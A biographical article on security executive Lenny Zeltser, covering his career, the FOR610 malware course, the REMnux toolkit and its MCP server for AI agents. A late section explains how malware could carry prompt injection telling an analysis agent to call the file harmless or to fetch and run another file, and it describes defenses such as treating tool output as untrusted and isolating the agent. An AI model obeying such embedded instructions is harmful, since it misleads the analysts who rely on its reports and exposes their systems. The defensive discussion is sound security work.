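# Lenny Zeltser: security career, malware analysis teaching and tools, and writing on AI

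## Education and security jobs, from system administrator to CISO of Axonius

Lenny Zeltser is an American cybersecurity executive and teacher. Security professionals mostly know him for two long-running side projects: FOR610, a course on taking malicious programs apart, and REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for the same work. Alongside them, he worked in system administration, consulting and product management before becoming chief information security officer (CISO) of Axonius, which makes software that companies use to keep track of their computers.

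Malware is software designed to do harm, such as by stealing passwords or locking up a company's files. Malware analysis means examining such software to learn what it does, how it works and how to detect it. It includes reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form, without its source code. The SANS Institute, which offers FOR610, is a US company that trains security professionals, and its affiliate GIAC certifies them. A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organization's security program.

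Most of the public record of Zeltser's career is his own account. Press releases and interviews back up his recent employers and job titles, but information about how well the work went comes largely from him.

### Degrees and first jobs

According to his *Security Leadership with a Business Mindset*, Zeltser studied computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and later business at MIT Sloan, where he earned an MBA. He gives no dates. In the SANS Institute profile *Lenny Zeltser*, he recalls starting as a Unix system administrator, moving to Windows administration, and then working briefly in software development. In each job he drifted toward security.

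In *My Story So Far and Your Own Career Journey*, Zeltser traces his interest in security to setting up his first firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted network traffic. He went on to network security and penetration testing, which involves attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. He was also one of the first people to earn the GIAC Security Expert certification.

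When David Strom asked him about a misstep for *Lenny Zeltser is teaching us how malware operates*, Zeltser described an early job at a startup that made web-based software. The company paid an outside vendor for an elaborate, highly redundant set of defenses. "It was really beautiful," he said, but it cost so much that the company ran out of money. He concluded that a security team has to consider what the business can afford, an idea he returned to years later as a CISO.

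### Savvis, NCR and Minerva Labs

Zeltser's first big management job was running the US security consulting practice at Savvis, a cloud provider that CenturyLink (now Lumen) later bought. According to a 2016 speaker biography for NYMJCSC, a New York security conference, he managed the national team and matched its expertise to the cloud services Savvis sold. Cloud computing was still new, and by his account the job was to help customers handle risks they hadn't faced before.

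Zeltser told Strom that security people tend to resist a new technology and then adopt it for their own purposes. His first example was the virtual local area network, which splits one physical network into several. Engineers designed it for performance, and security staff distrusted it but later used it to keep systems apart. He said the same had happened with virtual machines and cloud services, and was beginning to happen with containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run).

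Zeltser moved from Savvis to Radiant Systems, which became part of NCR. There he went from advising clients to owning a product, a managed security service, in which the provider runs a customer's defenses for a fee. He explained in *New Job, New Challenges, New Opportunities* that small and midsized businesses suffered outages and malware infections too, but couldn't afford the services that vendors had designed for large enterprises. The service was meant for them, and he started with retail and hospitality companies.

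In *Security Products and Services*, Zeltser called small customers a "long tail", because there are many of them and only a few big ones, and argued that a vendor needs different marketing, products and operations to serve them. By 2016 he was responsible for the financial success of NCR's security services. He now says that his product jobs taught him to think like a business owner.

Zeltser returned to malware work at Minerva Labs, an Israeli startup. Minerva (2016) announced that May that he had joined its advisory board while still a product director at a Fortune 500 company. He later joined Minerva full time, and the notes to a Security Weekly podcast interview, *Lenny Zeltser and Eddy Bobritsky, Minerva Labs*, give his title as VP of Products.

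Minerva's idea came from malware analysis. Analysts run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine where the files can do no damage. Many malicious programs therefore check for signs of a sandbox and shut down or go dormant if they find any. Minerva planted those signs on ordinary office PCs so that malware would shut itself down there too. This only works on malware that checks for a sandbox, which is presumably why the company marketed the product against evasive threats. Rapid7, a larger security vendor, eventually bought Minerva.

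### Axonius and its product

On 18 June Axonius (2019) announced that Zeltser had joined as vice president of product. The startup had just won the Innovation Sandbox contest at the RSA security conference. It sold cybersecurity asset management, which means listing every device, user and piece of software a company has and identifying which ones lack protection.

In *Joining Axonius to Tackle Cybersecurity Asset Management*, Zeltser argued that asset management had become harder as companies added cloud machines, employees' own phones and internet-connected gadgets, although it sounds like a solved problem and, he admitted, "utterly uncool". Older tools had trouble tracking equipment that came and went so quickly.

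Axonius connects to systems the customer already runs and matches up their records, rather than scanning the network or installing a monitoring program on every machine. If a laptop appears in the company directory and the Wi-Fi logs but not in the antivirus console, its antivirus program is probably missing or broken, which nobody looking at only one of those systems would notice. Axonius can't detect a device that leaves no record in any connected system, so the number of connections matters a lot. It advertised more than 270 in 2019 and more than 1,400 in 2026.

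Zeltser ran product management for about four months. Axonius (2019) named him CISO on 17 October to protect the company's information, expand its security architecture and promote a security culture among the staff. Dean Sysman, then chief executive, said Axonius made the appointment because it was signing up well-known customers and needed to show them that its own security was strong. Customers had reason to care, since an asset inventory shows which parts of their network are unprotected.

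The CISO post at Axonius was new. Zeltser now writes that he created it, but in the December 2025 version of *Security Leadership with a Business Mindset* he wrote only that he moved into a "newly-created" role. He had an advantage over most new CISOs because he already knew the company's goals and its people. He eventually ran IT as well as security.

### What he wrote about being a new CISO

Zeltser began writing about the job almost as soon as he started it. In Dark Reading's *Your First Month as a CISO*, he advised new CISOs to learn what worries colleagues and customers, what the organization expects of its security chief, and what the technical and human environment is like, including office politics, before planning anything. He also advised them to choose some quick projects that reduce a serious risk, lay groundwork, or earn goodwill by solving a problem colleagues care about.

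He then went through the checklists he had used. Security4Startups, a list that several CISOs first put together for young companies, helped him confirm that he hadn't missed a whole category of defenses. He used the Cybersecurity Defense Matrix to work out what each security product was for. It is a grid with the things to protect (devices, applications, networks, data, users) on one side and the stages of defense on the other. He found the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework "overwhelming" at first, so he was taking it in portions.

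To understand the technical surroundings, he advised starting with an inventory of IT assets, which is what Axonius sells. He returned to the theme in Hacker Valley Studio's *Hacker Valley Blue S2 Episode 4* (2021), a podcast episode sponsored by Axonius. Axonius clearly had a commercial interest in the advice, but it was also conventional, since the NIST framework of the time put "identify" first among its five functions.

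In *What's It Like for a New CISO?*, Zeltser reviewed his first six months in the job, which ended around April 2020. One of his team's first projects was single sign-on, which lets employees log in once to use all their work applications. Axonius followed "zero trust" principles, under which a machine gets no special access for being on the office network. Security then depends mostly on verifying who the user is, so identity was a sensible place to start. Single sign-on left staff with fewer passwords to manage and let the team control access and set up new accounts automatically.

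Many vendors of online software charge extra for single sign-on, often a lot extra, and Zeltser complained in the trade press that this pricing weakened their customers' security. After years of advising other people on their budgets, he also had to defend his own for the first time. He concluded that a request for security money fails when the people reviewing it can't see how it relates to the business.

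### Saying yes, and choosing how much insecurity to accept

On his career page, Zeltser writes that a CISO should build lasting trust in the company's products, look for ways to say "yes" to business plans while managing the risk, and know when to press a security demand and when to back off. He favors adopting new technology, including AI, in a practical and responsible way. He also says that reducing the number of places an attacker could get in strengthens the defense and saves money.

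One more principle is a recent addition, absent from the December 2025 version of the page: "Calibrate acceptable insecurity to enable business velocity." It sounds odd coming from a security chief. Zeltser, in *The Chief Insecurity Officer*, credits the thought to a friend, who was in turn channeling another security executive, Ian Amit. A business can't function without some exposure. Staff have to click links, and salespeople have to send proposals through channels that the company doesn't fully control. If colleagues expect the security team to get in the way, they stop consulting it. Zeltser therefore wants the CISO to aim for the right amount of insecurity, and he gives three steps for finding it:

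1. Learn how fast the company wants to move. A CISO should be able to name the products due to launch this quarter and the security decisions that could delay them.
2. Define which risks are acceptable, and be able to explain why in terms the chief financial officer would understand.
3. Measure the gap between the current state and the acceptable one, in both directions. A control that is too strict counts as a fault, just as a missing one does.

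His example for the third step is a marketing team that wants an AI writing tool. The security review takes six weeks, and by the second week half the team has signed up with personal email addresses. The company appears careful, but its text is already going into an unvetted tool through accounts it doesn't control. Zeltser asks whether the CISO could detect this and tell an acceptable workaround from a dangerous one. He presents the case as a test for the reader and doesn't claim that it happened at Axonius.

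Much of this is familiar risk management. Zeltser points to the ISO standards on "risk appetite" and complains only that they tend to produce policies with little connection to reality. Others also see the CISO as someone who helps the business. *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, an academic study by Ruth, Rivera and colleagues, uses the phrase "business enabler" in its subtitle. Zeltser adds an insistence on looking for controls that are too tight. Few security teams have much reason to do this, since people blame them for breaches and rarely for delays.

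The method doesn't settle the hard cases, though. Zeltser gives the example of a team that wants a language model to draft replies to customer support tickets containing names and account numbers. He leaves open whether this is acceptable, with or without the personal details removed first, so a CISO who follows all three steps will still have to use judgment. No one outside the company has published a measure of how well the approach worked at Axonius. The company grew during his time there, and CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported an earlier valuation of $2.6 billion and roughly $700 million in venture funding, but a valuation is weak evidence of how well a security program works.

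### The end of the Axonius post

In December 2025 Zeltser's career page still described the CISO job in the present tense. By 25 April 2026 the author note on Zeltser's blog no longer mentioned Axonius, and the career page has since changed to the past tense. On 1 September Axonius (2026) announced that Chris Jones, previously a deputy CISO at Cisco, had become its chief trust and security officer, and is to run its security strategy and advise customers. Axonius didn't mention Zeltser or call Jones a successor, but protecting the company's infrastructure and data was the core of Zeltser's job too.

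He most likely left the post between December 2025 and late April 2026. This estimate is based on the wording of web pages, which people often update late. On those pages, neither Zeltser nor Axonius gives a date or reason for his departure, and Zeltser doesn't name a new employer. In November 2026, the description of his site in its subscriber feed (Zeltser, 2026) was "Builder of security products and programs. Teacher of those who run them."

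Many online biographies are out of date and still list Zeltser as CISO of Axonius, including Dark Reading's undated contributor page, *Lenny Zeltser*, and an older SANS Institute profile.

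## The FOR610 malware course, the writing course and the cheat sheets

Zeltser has taught malware analysis longer than he held any of his day jobs. In *Teaching Malware Analysis and the Expanding Corpus of Knowledge*, he dates his first class to 2001, at SANSFIRE, a SANS conference in Washington. The evening session lasted two and a half hours and had 96 slides. He handed out chocolate-covered coffee beans because he worried that people who had sat in classes all day would doze off. He writes that antivirus companies kept most of the expertise to themselves then, but that the amount you had to learn to handle a typical sample was limited.

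### How the course grew

The session grew to two evenings with hands-on labs in 2002, and to two full days by 2004. Students kept asking for something more advanced, so in 2008 the course doubled to four days. Zeltser's *Expansion of the SANS Reverse-Engineering Malware (REM) Course in 2008* credits the new half mainly to Pedro Bueno, Michael Murr, Jim Shewmaker and Bojan Zdrnja. The new half covered reading malicious code and getting past the defenses that malware authors build into it. FOR610 has been a joint work ever since, which is why SANS usually calls Zeltser its "primary author".

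The course gained a fifth day in 2010. According to Zeltser's *Expansion of the SANS Reverse-Engineering Malware (REM) Course FOR610 in 2010*, the new day added material on malicious Office and PDF files and on memory forensics (searching a snapshot of a computer's working memory for traces of an infection). The course also adopted REMnux, his new Linux toolkit, for its labs. Around the same time, SANS moved the class into its forensics curriculum, which presumably explains why SEC610 became FOR610. In 2013, Jake Williams built the sixth day, a capture-the-flag contest in which students solve puzzles using malware.

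The exercises change as malware does. In *Retired Malware Samples*, Zeltser recalls a Flash advertisement that overwrote the victim's clipboard with a malicious web address. Flash is gone, but he later read about malware that used the same trick to replace Bitcoin addresses with the attacker's own.

The SANS Institute's current *FOR610* course page credits Zeltser and Ryan Chapman and has a new subtitle, "Malware Analysis in the Age of AI". As recently as July 2025, SANS listed Anuj Soni as co-creator; Soni also wrote FOR710, the advanced course that follows FOR610. FOR610 takes six days in a classroom or 36 hours at the student's own pace. SANS gives the number of labs as 42 in one place and 48 in another. Students need to know what a variable and a loop are, but they don't need programming experience.

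On the first day, students give a suspicious program to an AI agent, a system in which an AI model chooses steps and uses tools to complete a task. The agent returns a "polished, confident-sounding report", which students then check against their own lab work. The second day covers reading code. The third follows an infection from a fake CAPTCHA ("prove you're human" test) through several scripts to the final program. Students then spend two days on malware that hides its code or resists analysis, and finish with the contest.

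In 2025 the third day of FOR610 still covered Office macros and RTF documents, but the new syllabus doesn't mention either. The related certification exam tests both, so the exam seems to lag behind the course.

### Four stages, and one program taken through them

Zeltser sorts the work into four stages in *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis*: fully automated analysis, static properties, interactive behavior and manual code reversing. He draws them as a pyramid with the easiest at the bottom and credits a similar diagram by Alissa Torres.

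In his slides for an RSA Conference talk, *Practical Malware Analysis Essentials for Incident Responders*, he applies the middle two stages to a real Windows program, RNMON.exe. The talk skips the sandbox run and the code reading, so this report uses other sources for those stages.

An automated sandbox runs the file and reports which files it touched, which Windows settings it changed and which machines it tried to contact. This takes minutes and little skill, so a team can process huge numbers of files and save its analysts for the unusual ones. But sandboxes can miss evasive malware and behavior that only starts under particular conditions, as Zeltser (2021) warns in *How You Can Start Learning Malware Analysis*.

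Static properties are the details an analyst can collect without running the program, so they are available even if the program would have shown no activity when run. Zeltser opened RNMON.exe in PeStudio, which lists these details and flags odd ones. The file held little readable text and relied on very few Windows functions. Both are signs of a packer, a tool that compresses or scrambles a program's code, which is then restored when the program runs. He notes that packing is unusual but not malicious in itself. The file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, also let him check whether anyone had analyzed the same file before.

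Packing limits what a static examination can find, so the next step was to run the program on an isolated Windows machine with monitoring tools on. The program copied itself into a folder named OracleJava as "javaw.exe", the name of a genuine Java program, and set itself to start automatically. It wrote an encoded file and tried to reach an outside internet address. Its memory now contained readable text, including "Download and Run".

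A good sandbox might have reported much of this, but an analyst can change the lab and try again. The malware's first connection had failed because the lab was cut off from the internet, so Zeltser redirected the traffic to a web server on a nearby Linux machine. About a minute after launch, the malware connected and sent the username and computer name. He then guessed that "Download and Run" was a command from the attacker, and had his server send it with the address of a test program. The malware downloaded and saved the test program but never ran it, "perhaps due to a bug or an analyst error".

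At that point he knew how to detect the infection, but not what the attacker wanted, which was probably payment card data. CISA's *Backoff Point-of-Sale Malware*, a US government alert from July 2014, describes a family of malware that infects cash-register systems and searches their memory for card data. Most versions also record keystrokes. Several share RNMON.exe's folder, file name and mutex (a named marker that malware often uses to tell whether it is already running), but the web paths are different, so RNMON.exe is more likely a close relative than one of the exact versions in the alert. The Secret Service estimated that Backoff had affected more than 1,000 US businesses.

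A lab machine with no card data on it would give little hint of this, but reading the code can reveal it. CISA also explains how Backoff encrypts what it steals. The malware joins a random ID, a fixed string and the victim's user and computer names, then turns the result into a password. CISA doesn't describe how the analysts worked this out, but it would be very hard to guess from network traffic alone.

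Reading code is slow and the skill is rare, so many investigations never reach that stage. The stages also overlap. For example, an analyst who finds the password recipe in the code can go back and decrypt traffic captured earlier. Zeltser compares the process to "wash, rinse, repeat", ending only when the analyst runs out of time.

### Has the course shaped the field?

On his career page, Zeltser describes FOR610 as the malware analysis course "that has shaped the field". The SANS Institute says thousands of malware analysts got their start in the course. Both benefit from promoting it, and neither gives enrollment figures. The student praise on Zeltser's SANS profile is also promotional. Computer Weekly's *Winning the cyber arms race in the classroom* confirms that he created the course, but that doesn't show how influential it has been.

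FOR610 is clearly in demand. In July 2025 the SANS Institute was charging $8,780 for the course and had 16 offerings on its schedule, including classes in Tokyo, London, Singapore and Paris with instructors other than Zeltser. The course has lasted 25 years, probably because employers think it's worth the price.

The best outside evidence concerns the GIAC Reverse Engineering Malware certification, or GREM, which was already based on the course in 2008. The exam has 66 questions in three hours, and candidates work with real tools on virtual machines. GIAC marks it as recognized under DoD 8140, the US Defense Department's system for deciding which qualifications count toward its cybersecurity jobs. O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, also has an entry for it. Neither department profits from the course, but they recognize the exam rather than the course, and people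 can also prepare for the exam through work experience or other study. GIAC's page for the certification doesn't give the number of holders.

CyberDefenders' *Malware analysis*, a 2026 guide from another training company, also uses four stages, from automated triage to manual code reversing. The similarity might come from Zeltser's influence or Torres's, or this might just be the obvious way to arrange the work.

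This evidence suggests that FOR610 is a well-established way into malware analysis and that large employers value the exam tied to it, but it doesn't show that the course changed how analysts work.

### Fellow, Security Expert and former board member

Zeltser is a Faculty Fellow at the SANS Institute, which called Fellow its "highest distinction" in a press release about another instructor. SANS gives this honor to its own teachers, so it mostly reflects his standing there.

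The GIAC Security Expert certification is harder to dismiss, because candidates have to pass a difficult practical exam. GIAC introduced it in 2003, and Pike writes in *Meet the New GSE* that only 255 people had earned it by the end of 2019. In its last years, the old version involved a 15-hour lab, which GIAC ran twice a year for up to 30 people at a time. Pike, a GIAC employee, remembers reading a post in June 2003 about "Lenny and John" and thinking of them as heroes. He doesn't give surnames, but the post fits SANS's statement that Zeltser was among the first to earn the certification.

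Zeltser no longer sits on the board of the SANS Technology Institute, the college that SANS runs. In April 2024 the institute listed him as a representative of the information security community. Its current list, *Board of Directors*, has David Kennedy in that role and doesn't include Zeltser. An older SANS profile, still online in November 2025, described him as someone who "currently serves" on the board, but it also listed him as an adviser to Minerva Labs, which Rapid7 had bought by then.

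### SEC402 and writing for busy readers

Zeltser's other SANS course, SEC402, "Cybersecurity Writing: Hack the Reader", is a 12-hour self-paced class for security staff whose reports go unread. He ran into a similar problem with his own budget requests as a CISO.

The writing course covers five "golden elements": structure, look, words, tone and information. The SANS Institute's *SEC402* syllabus allots ten of the twelve hours to the first four, and only an hour and a half to what belongs in an incident report, a security assessment or a threat report. This suggests Zeltser thinks security people usually have the facts but communicate them poorly.

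Students learn mostly by finding and fixing faults in other people's security writing. For example, a slide headed "Burying the main point" from his talk *Top 10 Writing Mistakes in Cybersecurity and How You Can Avoid Them* reproduces a paragraph of advice on investigating an attacker's servers. The paragraph spends two sentences on reasons for hiding where you're connecting from, and only reaches its main point, introduced by "That's why", in the third.

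The "hacking" in the title means getting a message across to a reader who is barely paying attention. In *A Cybersecurity Writing Course for You*, Zeltser recommends headings that state the main points, so that they can persuade someone who reads nothing else, and captions that guide what a reader concludes from a glance at a chart. The course now also covers using AI to draft and critique text, and treats AI as a new kind of reader.

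### The cheat sheets

Zeltser's cheat sheets follow the same advice about busy readers. They are short reference guides that he says are for professionals who face a difficult situation unprepared. The series had begun by 7 December 2009, when Wanner's *Cheat Sheet* (2009) announced the one on malicious documents as "another in the excellent series". Wanner and Zeltser were both volunteers at the Internet Storm Center, a SANS project that tracks attacks.

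Zeltser's *Cheat Sheets* now lists 17 sheets. Several deal with malware or incident response, including what to check in the logs after a break-in and how to handle a flood of traffic meant to knock a website offline. Others cover writing, job hunting, managing security products and getting along with colleagues, and a 2026 sheet covers AI-assisted analysis. "How to Suck at Information Security" is a joke list of mistakes. One is locking systems down so tightly that people struggle to work, which he also complains about in *The Chief Insecurity Officer*.

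Zeltser says he kept his malware cheat sheets to one page "to force myself to be selective and succinct". Readers can print a PDF or edit a Word file. The document sheet has a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it as long as they credit him.

That sheet, *Analyzing Malicious Documents*, starts with six steps:

1. Examine the file for anomalies.
2. Locate any embedded code.
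3. Extract it.
4. Untangle the code if someone has disguised it.
5. Emulate or debug any shellcode, meaning small pieces of machine code that an attack runs directly.
6. Work out what happens next in the infection.

The rest is mostly commands for carrying them out and warning signs to look for. For example, if an employee forwards a suspicious PDF invoice, the analyst can run pdfid.py, which lists risky keywords in the file. The sheet explains that /OpenAction makes something happen automatically, /JavaScript can specify a script to run, and /URI opens a web address, perhaps for phishing. It also warns that attackers may write /JavaScript as /J#61vaScript, where "#61" stands for "a", so a search for the plain word would miss it.

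If pdfid.py finds a script, the analyst uses pdf-parser.py to display the part of the file that contains it and save a decoded copy. The sheet lists tools for deobfuscating JavaScript or running it in emulation, which may reveal the address of the next download. If the invoice has only a picture of a QR code, the sheet includes a command for decoding it.

An experienced analyst already knows all this but may not remember the exact command. A beginner could follow the steps and still get stuck, because the sheet doesn't explain how to tell a hostile script from a harmless one, which takes training or practice.

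The sheets also need upkeep. Version 3.0 of *Analyzing Malicious Documents* recommended peepdf, Hachoir-urwid and FileInsight, which the current version omits, though it still includes pdfid.py. The general malware sheet has changed more. *Reverse-Engineering Malware*, an early version from when the course was still SEC610, listed setting up an isolated lab as the first step. A later version, SANS Institute's *Malware Analysis Cheat Sheet*, put an automated sandbox first, and Zeltser's summary of the current sheet starts with "triaging with an AI agent or sandbox".

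## REMnux, the malware analysis toolkit, and its connection to AI agents

REMnux is a free version of Linux with more than 200 free malware analysis tools already installed and configured. Hundreds of these tools exist, such as pdfid.py and pdf-parser.py, which are on Zeltser's cheat sheet for checking a suspicious PDF. Different people wrote the tools, and each tool has its own installation steps and supporting software. With REMnux, an analyst can start on the malware without setting up the included tools first.

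Zeltser told Help Net Security that REMnux is to malware analysis "as Kali is to penetration testing" (*REMnux toolkit for malware analysis version 7 released*). Kali, a Linux toolkit for penetration testers, has some forensic tools, but you usually have to add others to analyze malware properly, according to eSecurity Planet's *REMnux*.

### From a teaching aid to version 8

Zeltser released REMnux in July 2010. He writes in *REMnux v8* that he wanted to package the programs he needed for teaching and share them with other analysts. Trailrunner7 reported in a Slashdot post about the launch, *REMnux, the Malware Analysis Linux OS*, that students had been asking Zeltser for years which tools to use.

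The early releases mostly added tools and made the system easier to run. In *Announcing REMnux Version 2*, Zeltser listed new programs for studying malicious websites and Flash files. In December 2011, he rebuilt REMnux on a newer edition of Ubuntu Linux to make it easier to maintain (*Version 3 Release of the REMnux Linux Distro for Malware Analysis*, 2011). In April 2013, he adopted a file format that worked in both VMware and VirtualBox, two popular programs for running virtual machines (*Version 4 Release of the REMnux Linux Distro for Malware Analysis*, 2013). In May 2014, he released version 5, which had more tools for malware that attacks Linux itself (Zeltser, 2014).

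Before version 6, users had to download the whole system again to get a new release. In *Version 6 Release of the REMnux Linux Distro for Malware Analysis*, Zeltser introduced a command that updates the tools in place. Users could also add REMnux to an existing Ubuntu machine. Nestor (2015) covered the release on 9 June in *Ubuntu-Based REMnux 6.0 Linux Distro for Malware Analysis Officially Released*.

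Version 7 came out another five years later, in July 2020, as a full rewrite, according to the slides for Zeltser's *What's New in REMnux v7* (2020). Each tool now has a "state file", a recipe that the installer follows to set it up. Outsiders can propose a tool by submitting a recipe for review.

REMnux version 8 came out about fifteen years after the first release. It has a newer Ubuntu base and a new installer, but the biggest change is that AI agents can now operate the tools.

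### Who writes it and how people run it

Zeltser founded REMnux and is its primary maintainer, but other people wrote most of its tools. In *Version 7 of the REMnux Distro Is Now Available*, he wrote that without their authors "we'd still be stuck analyzing malware with nothing more than pen and paper". The collection depends on those authors staying interested, and some tools have faded as their maintainers changed jobs or moved on.

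Zeltser also has help with packaging and hosting. David Westcott set up many of the programs in version 5. Erik Kristensen designed the recipe system and the new installer, and Corey Forman packages and tests tools. Cloudflare and Docker help host the downloads for free.

Most newcomers run REMnux as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which the REMnux documentation describes as the easiest way to start. The download is about 8 GB, and a separate edition for recent Macs lacks a few tools. REMnux also runs as a container, which is lighter and more convenient, or on a rented Amazon server. Zeltser points out that the virtual machine has a desktop for graphical tools and is easier to attach to an isolated network. If the malware does something unexpected, the analyst can delete the virtual machine or container and start again.

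### How the MCP server works

A chatbot can comment on results that an analyst pastes in, but an AI agent can run a tool, read the result and decide what to run next. To do this, the agent needs access to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides this access through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

REMnux's *Use Artificial Intelligence* credits Zeltser as the author of the REMnux MCP server. It also lists AI add-ons by others, including one by Jason Tang that connects to Ghidra, a program for reading compiled code.

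In *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, Zeltser divides the work four ways. The analyst asks the questions, such as whether a program contacts an attacker's server, and judges the answers. The agent plans the investigation, chooses tools and interprets their output, and can write a short program if no existing tool fits. The MCP server passes the agent's commands to the tools and gives the agent advice on using them. The tools run on REMnux.

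The advice matters because an agent with 200 tools could easily pick poor ones or use good ones badly. When the agent submits a file, the server identifies its type and runs suitable tools at one of three levels of depth. At the standard level, it runs about 16 tools on a Windows program in a single step, and a different set on a PDF. The agent can also ask for a list of suitable tools without running them, or run any command.

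The server also has to determine whether a tool succeeded. Command-line programs return a number called an exit code when they finish, and zero normally means success. But many malware tools return a nonzero code when they find a match. One of Zeltser's examples is YARA, which searches files for patterns that researchers have linked to malware. A general-purpose connection would report a YARA match as an error, so the agent might discard the result. The REMnux server has a separate rule for each tool.

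A lack of findings can be misleading too. The server used to label a tool's result "clean" when it couldn't interpret the tool's output, which an agent could have taken as a sign that the file was harmless. The server now labels such results "not_assessed", according to the REMnux README, and even a "clean" result means only that one tool found nothing.

Long output is another problem, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. If the combined output exceeds about 32 KB, the server sends a summary with the main findings and the indicators of compromise, such as web addresses that could help detect the malware elsewhere. It saves the full output to files that the agent or analyst can open later.

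Zeltser also changed the wording of the results. Analysis tools often flag ordinary Windows functions as "suspicious", and an agent may treat that label as a conclusion. One such function is GetProcAddress, which lets a program look up other functions while it runs. Malware uses it, but so does almost every other Windows program. In a talk description for Blue Team Con, a security conference in Chicago, Zeltser (2026) complained that generic agents "label every API call as suspicious". His server uses "notable" instead and prompts the agent to consider harmless explanations, but the tools still detect the same things. He gives no figures on how often these changes alter an agent's verdict.

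### The AutoIt information stealer

Zeltser's *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer* presents a session in which an agent, working largely on its own, made more than 30 tool calls to analyze ACWEBaQ.exe, a 4.2 MB Windows program.

The agent copied the file to REMnux, unzipped it and confirmed that it was a 64-bit Windows program, all within a few seconds. It then asked for a standard analysis. Sixteen tools ran in 51 seconds and found two layers of packaging. The outer layer was a self-extracting archive, which contained a program made with AutoIt, a language for automating Windows.

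Next, the agent opened the archive and found nine files with names like Boston.vss, Apr, Dad, Foo and Lay. Boston.vss was a disguised script that assigned single letters to variables with meaningless names, then used them to spell out its commands. For example, "Pointing" stood for "s" and "Toolbox" for "t", so `%Pointing%e%Toolbox%` meant "set". The agent worked through more than 50 of these substitutions.

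The decoded script contained instructions for assembling a program from fragments. It wrote "MZ", the two letters at the start of every Windows program, into a new file called Sought.exe. It then removed some filler from Apr, joined Apr to the other three fragments and ran the result. The agent wrote a short Python program that joined the pieces the same way without running the malware, which gave it a complete 1.1 MB program to study.

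A deep analysis of that program took about seven minutes. Twenty-two YARA rules matched, including ones that detect keystroke recording and screen capture, and a tool called capa detected code for handling credit card numbers. The agent concluded that the program was an information stealer.

Unpacking the script is the most impressive part, and anyone can check it by following the substitutions. The list of what the malware does is less reliable. Zeltser warns that labels from YARA and capa come from pattern matching and aren't definitive. AutoIt programs also contain a general-purpose interpreter that can read the screen, edit Windows settings and connect to websites, whether or not the script uses those features, so some of the matches may come from the interpreter. The walkthrough doesn't show the agent decrypting the archive's encrypted files, which Sought.exe was meant to unlock when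 it ran and which may well contain the most important instructions.

The server now addresses this kind of problem by separating capa matches based on code from those based only on text or other data in the file. It can also check whether any code refers to a particular piece of text. Even so, finding the code doesn't prove the malware ever runs it.

Zeltser says the analysis took about eight minutes. The two big scans took almost exactly that long, so his figure probably leaves out most of the time the model spent working between them.

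### The fake Chrome installer, and what the sessions prove

An agent had more trouble in the session Zeltser describes in *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*. The analysis took 27 calls over two sittings, or about ten minutes. The tools first misidentified the file, cherome.exe, as an AutoIt program and as the product of a common packer, and attempts to unpack it failed. The file was built with Gentee, a little-known system for creating installers.

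No standard tool could open the Gentee archive, so the agent found documentation for the format online and wrote a program to read the archive's table of contents. The table listed a Chrome installer, a program for creating a Cloudflare tunnel (a hidden route for the attacker's traffic) and an encoded script. Zeltser concludes that Chrome was a decoy and that the script ran the attack. That is plausible, but the agent hadn't read the script, only its name and size. It never extracted the three files, and its simulation of the installer stopped before the second stage.

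In the Blue Team Con description, Zeltser says the system completed full investigations of real malware in about 10 minutes with 25 to 30 tool calls. The two cases he mentions match these sessions, so the figures may come from a small number of runs. "Full" also overstates how complete the Chrome investigation was.

Zeltser chose the samples for these demonstrations. The sessions show that an agent can do some difficult unpacking quickly, but he gives no error rate and doesn't compare the results with those of a human analyst or of the same agent without his server.

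### Malware that talks to the agent

Prompt injection is text hidden in material that an AI reads, written to make the AI follow an attacker's instructions. Malware analysis agents are an obvious target because they read files that criminals wrote. A program could contain an instruction to report the program as harmless, or to download and run another file.

The MCP server instructs agents to treat everything the tools return as untrusted data. It leaves suspicious sentences in place because analysts need to see exactly what the attacker put in the file. According to the README, a determined attacker can get past such instructions, and the server relies on isolation to limit the damage.

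In *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux* (2026), Zeltser describes a setup with a Windows machine and a REMnux machine on a private network with no internet access. REMnux answers the malware's attempts to connect, much as the nearby Linux machine did when he examined RNMON.exe. He also recommends running the agent on REMnux, a disposable machine, because an agent hijacked by malware on the analyst's own computer can do harm there.

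An agent on REMnux still needs to reach its AI model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. Zeltser therefore allows REMnux to connect only to a short list of approved addresses, and the AI provider can be the only one. This leaves a hijacked agent with fewer places to send data to or fetch files from. But it can also block downloads the analysis needs. In the Chrome session, the agent downloaded the sample directly from the attacker's online storage, which it couldn't have done if only the AI provider had been approved. When a task needs wider access, Zeltser advises stopping the agent, opening the connection, and closing it afterwards.

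None of these protections is complete. Software on a machine may be able to undo restrictions set on that same machine, so Zeltser suggests also enforcing them from outside it. An approved address can give access to more services than the analyst intended. Moving files between REMnux and the analyst's computer is another risk, and Zeltser has already had to fix a flaw in how the server did this.

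Isolation doesn't protect the data that the agent sends out in its normal work. The malware sample stays on REMnux, but text from it and summaries of the findings go to the AI provider. If the malware was built to attack one company, that text might include the company's internal names or stolen information. Zeltser tells analysts to choose a provider whose data policies they trust. The REMnux guide to using AI also warns against free or default models that might train on the data. Analysts can avoid using a provider by running a model on their own equipment, but Zeltser notes that few people have a capable one.

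His last safeguard is the analyst, who should treat the agent's conclusions as hypotheses to verify. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (2026), Zeltser gives this job to a person even when the agent leads the work. This is slightly at odds with his claim that agents give beginners access to techniques they might not otherwise have. A beginner who couldn't have decoded the AutoIt script will also struggle to tell whether the agent decoded it correctly. The exercise on FOR610's first day gives students some practice in such checking.

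### Use by other people

A malware course at Portland State University uses REMnux as its "primary analysis environment", according to the university's *Environment Configuration* page. In summer 2026 the course also covered the REMnux MCP server. The university's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* shows students how to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the toolkit and give the agent a malware sample.

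Portland State University's *AI-Assisted Security Analysis* is fairly cautious, describing the server's protections as "mitigations, not guarantees". It instructs students to read the raw output as well as the agent's summary, and to confirm any high-confidence verdict with at least two independent tools. But one suggested prompt asks the agent to examine a file called malware.exe and "flag anything suspicious", which invites the bias that Zeltser's neutral wording is meant to prevent.

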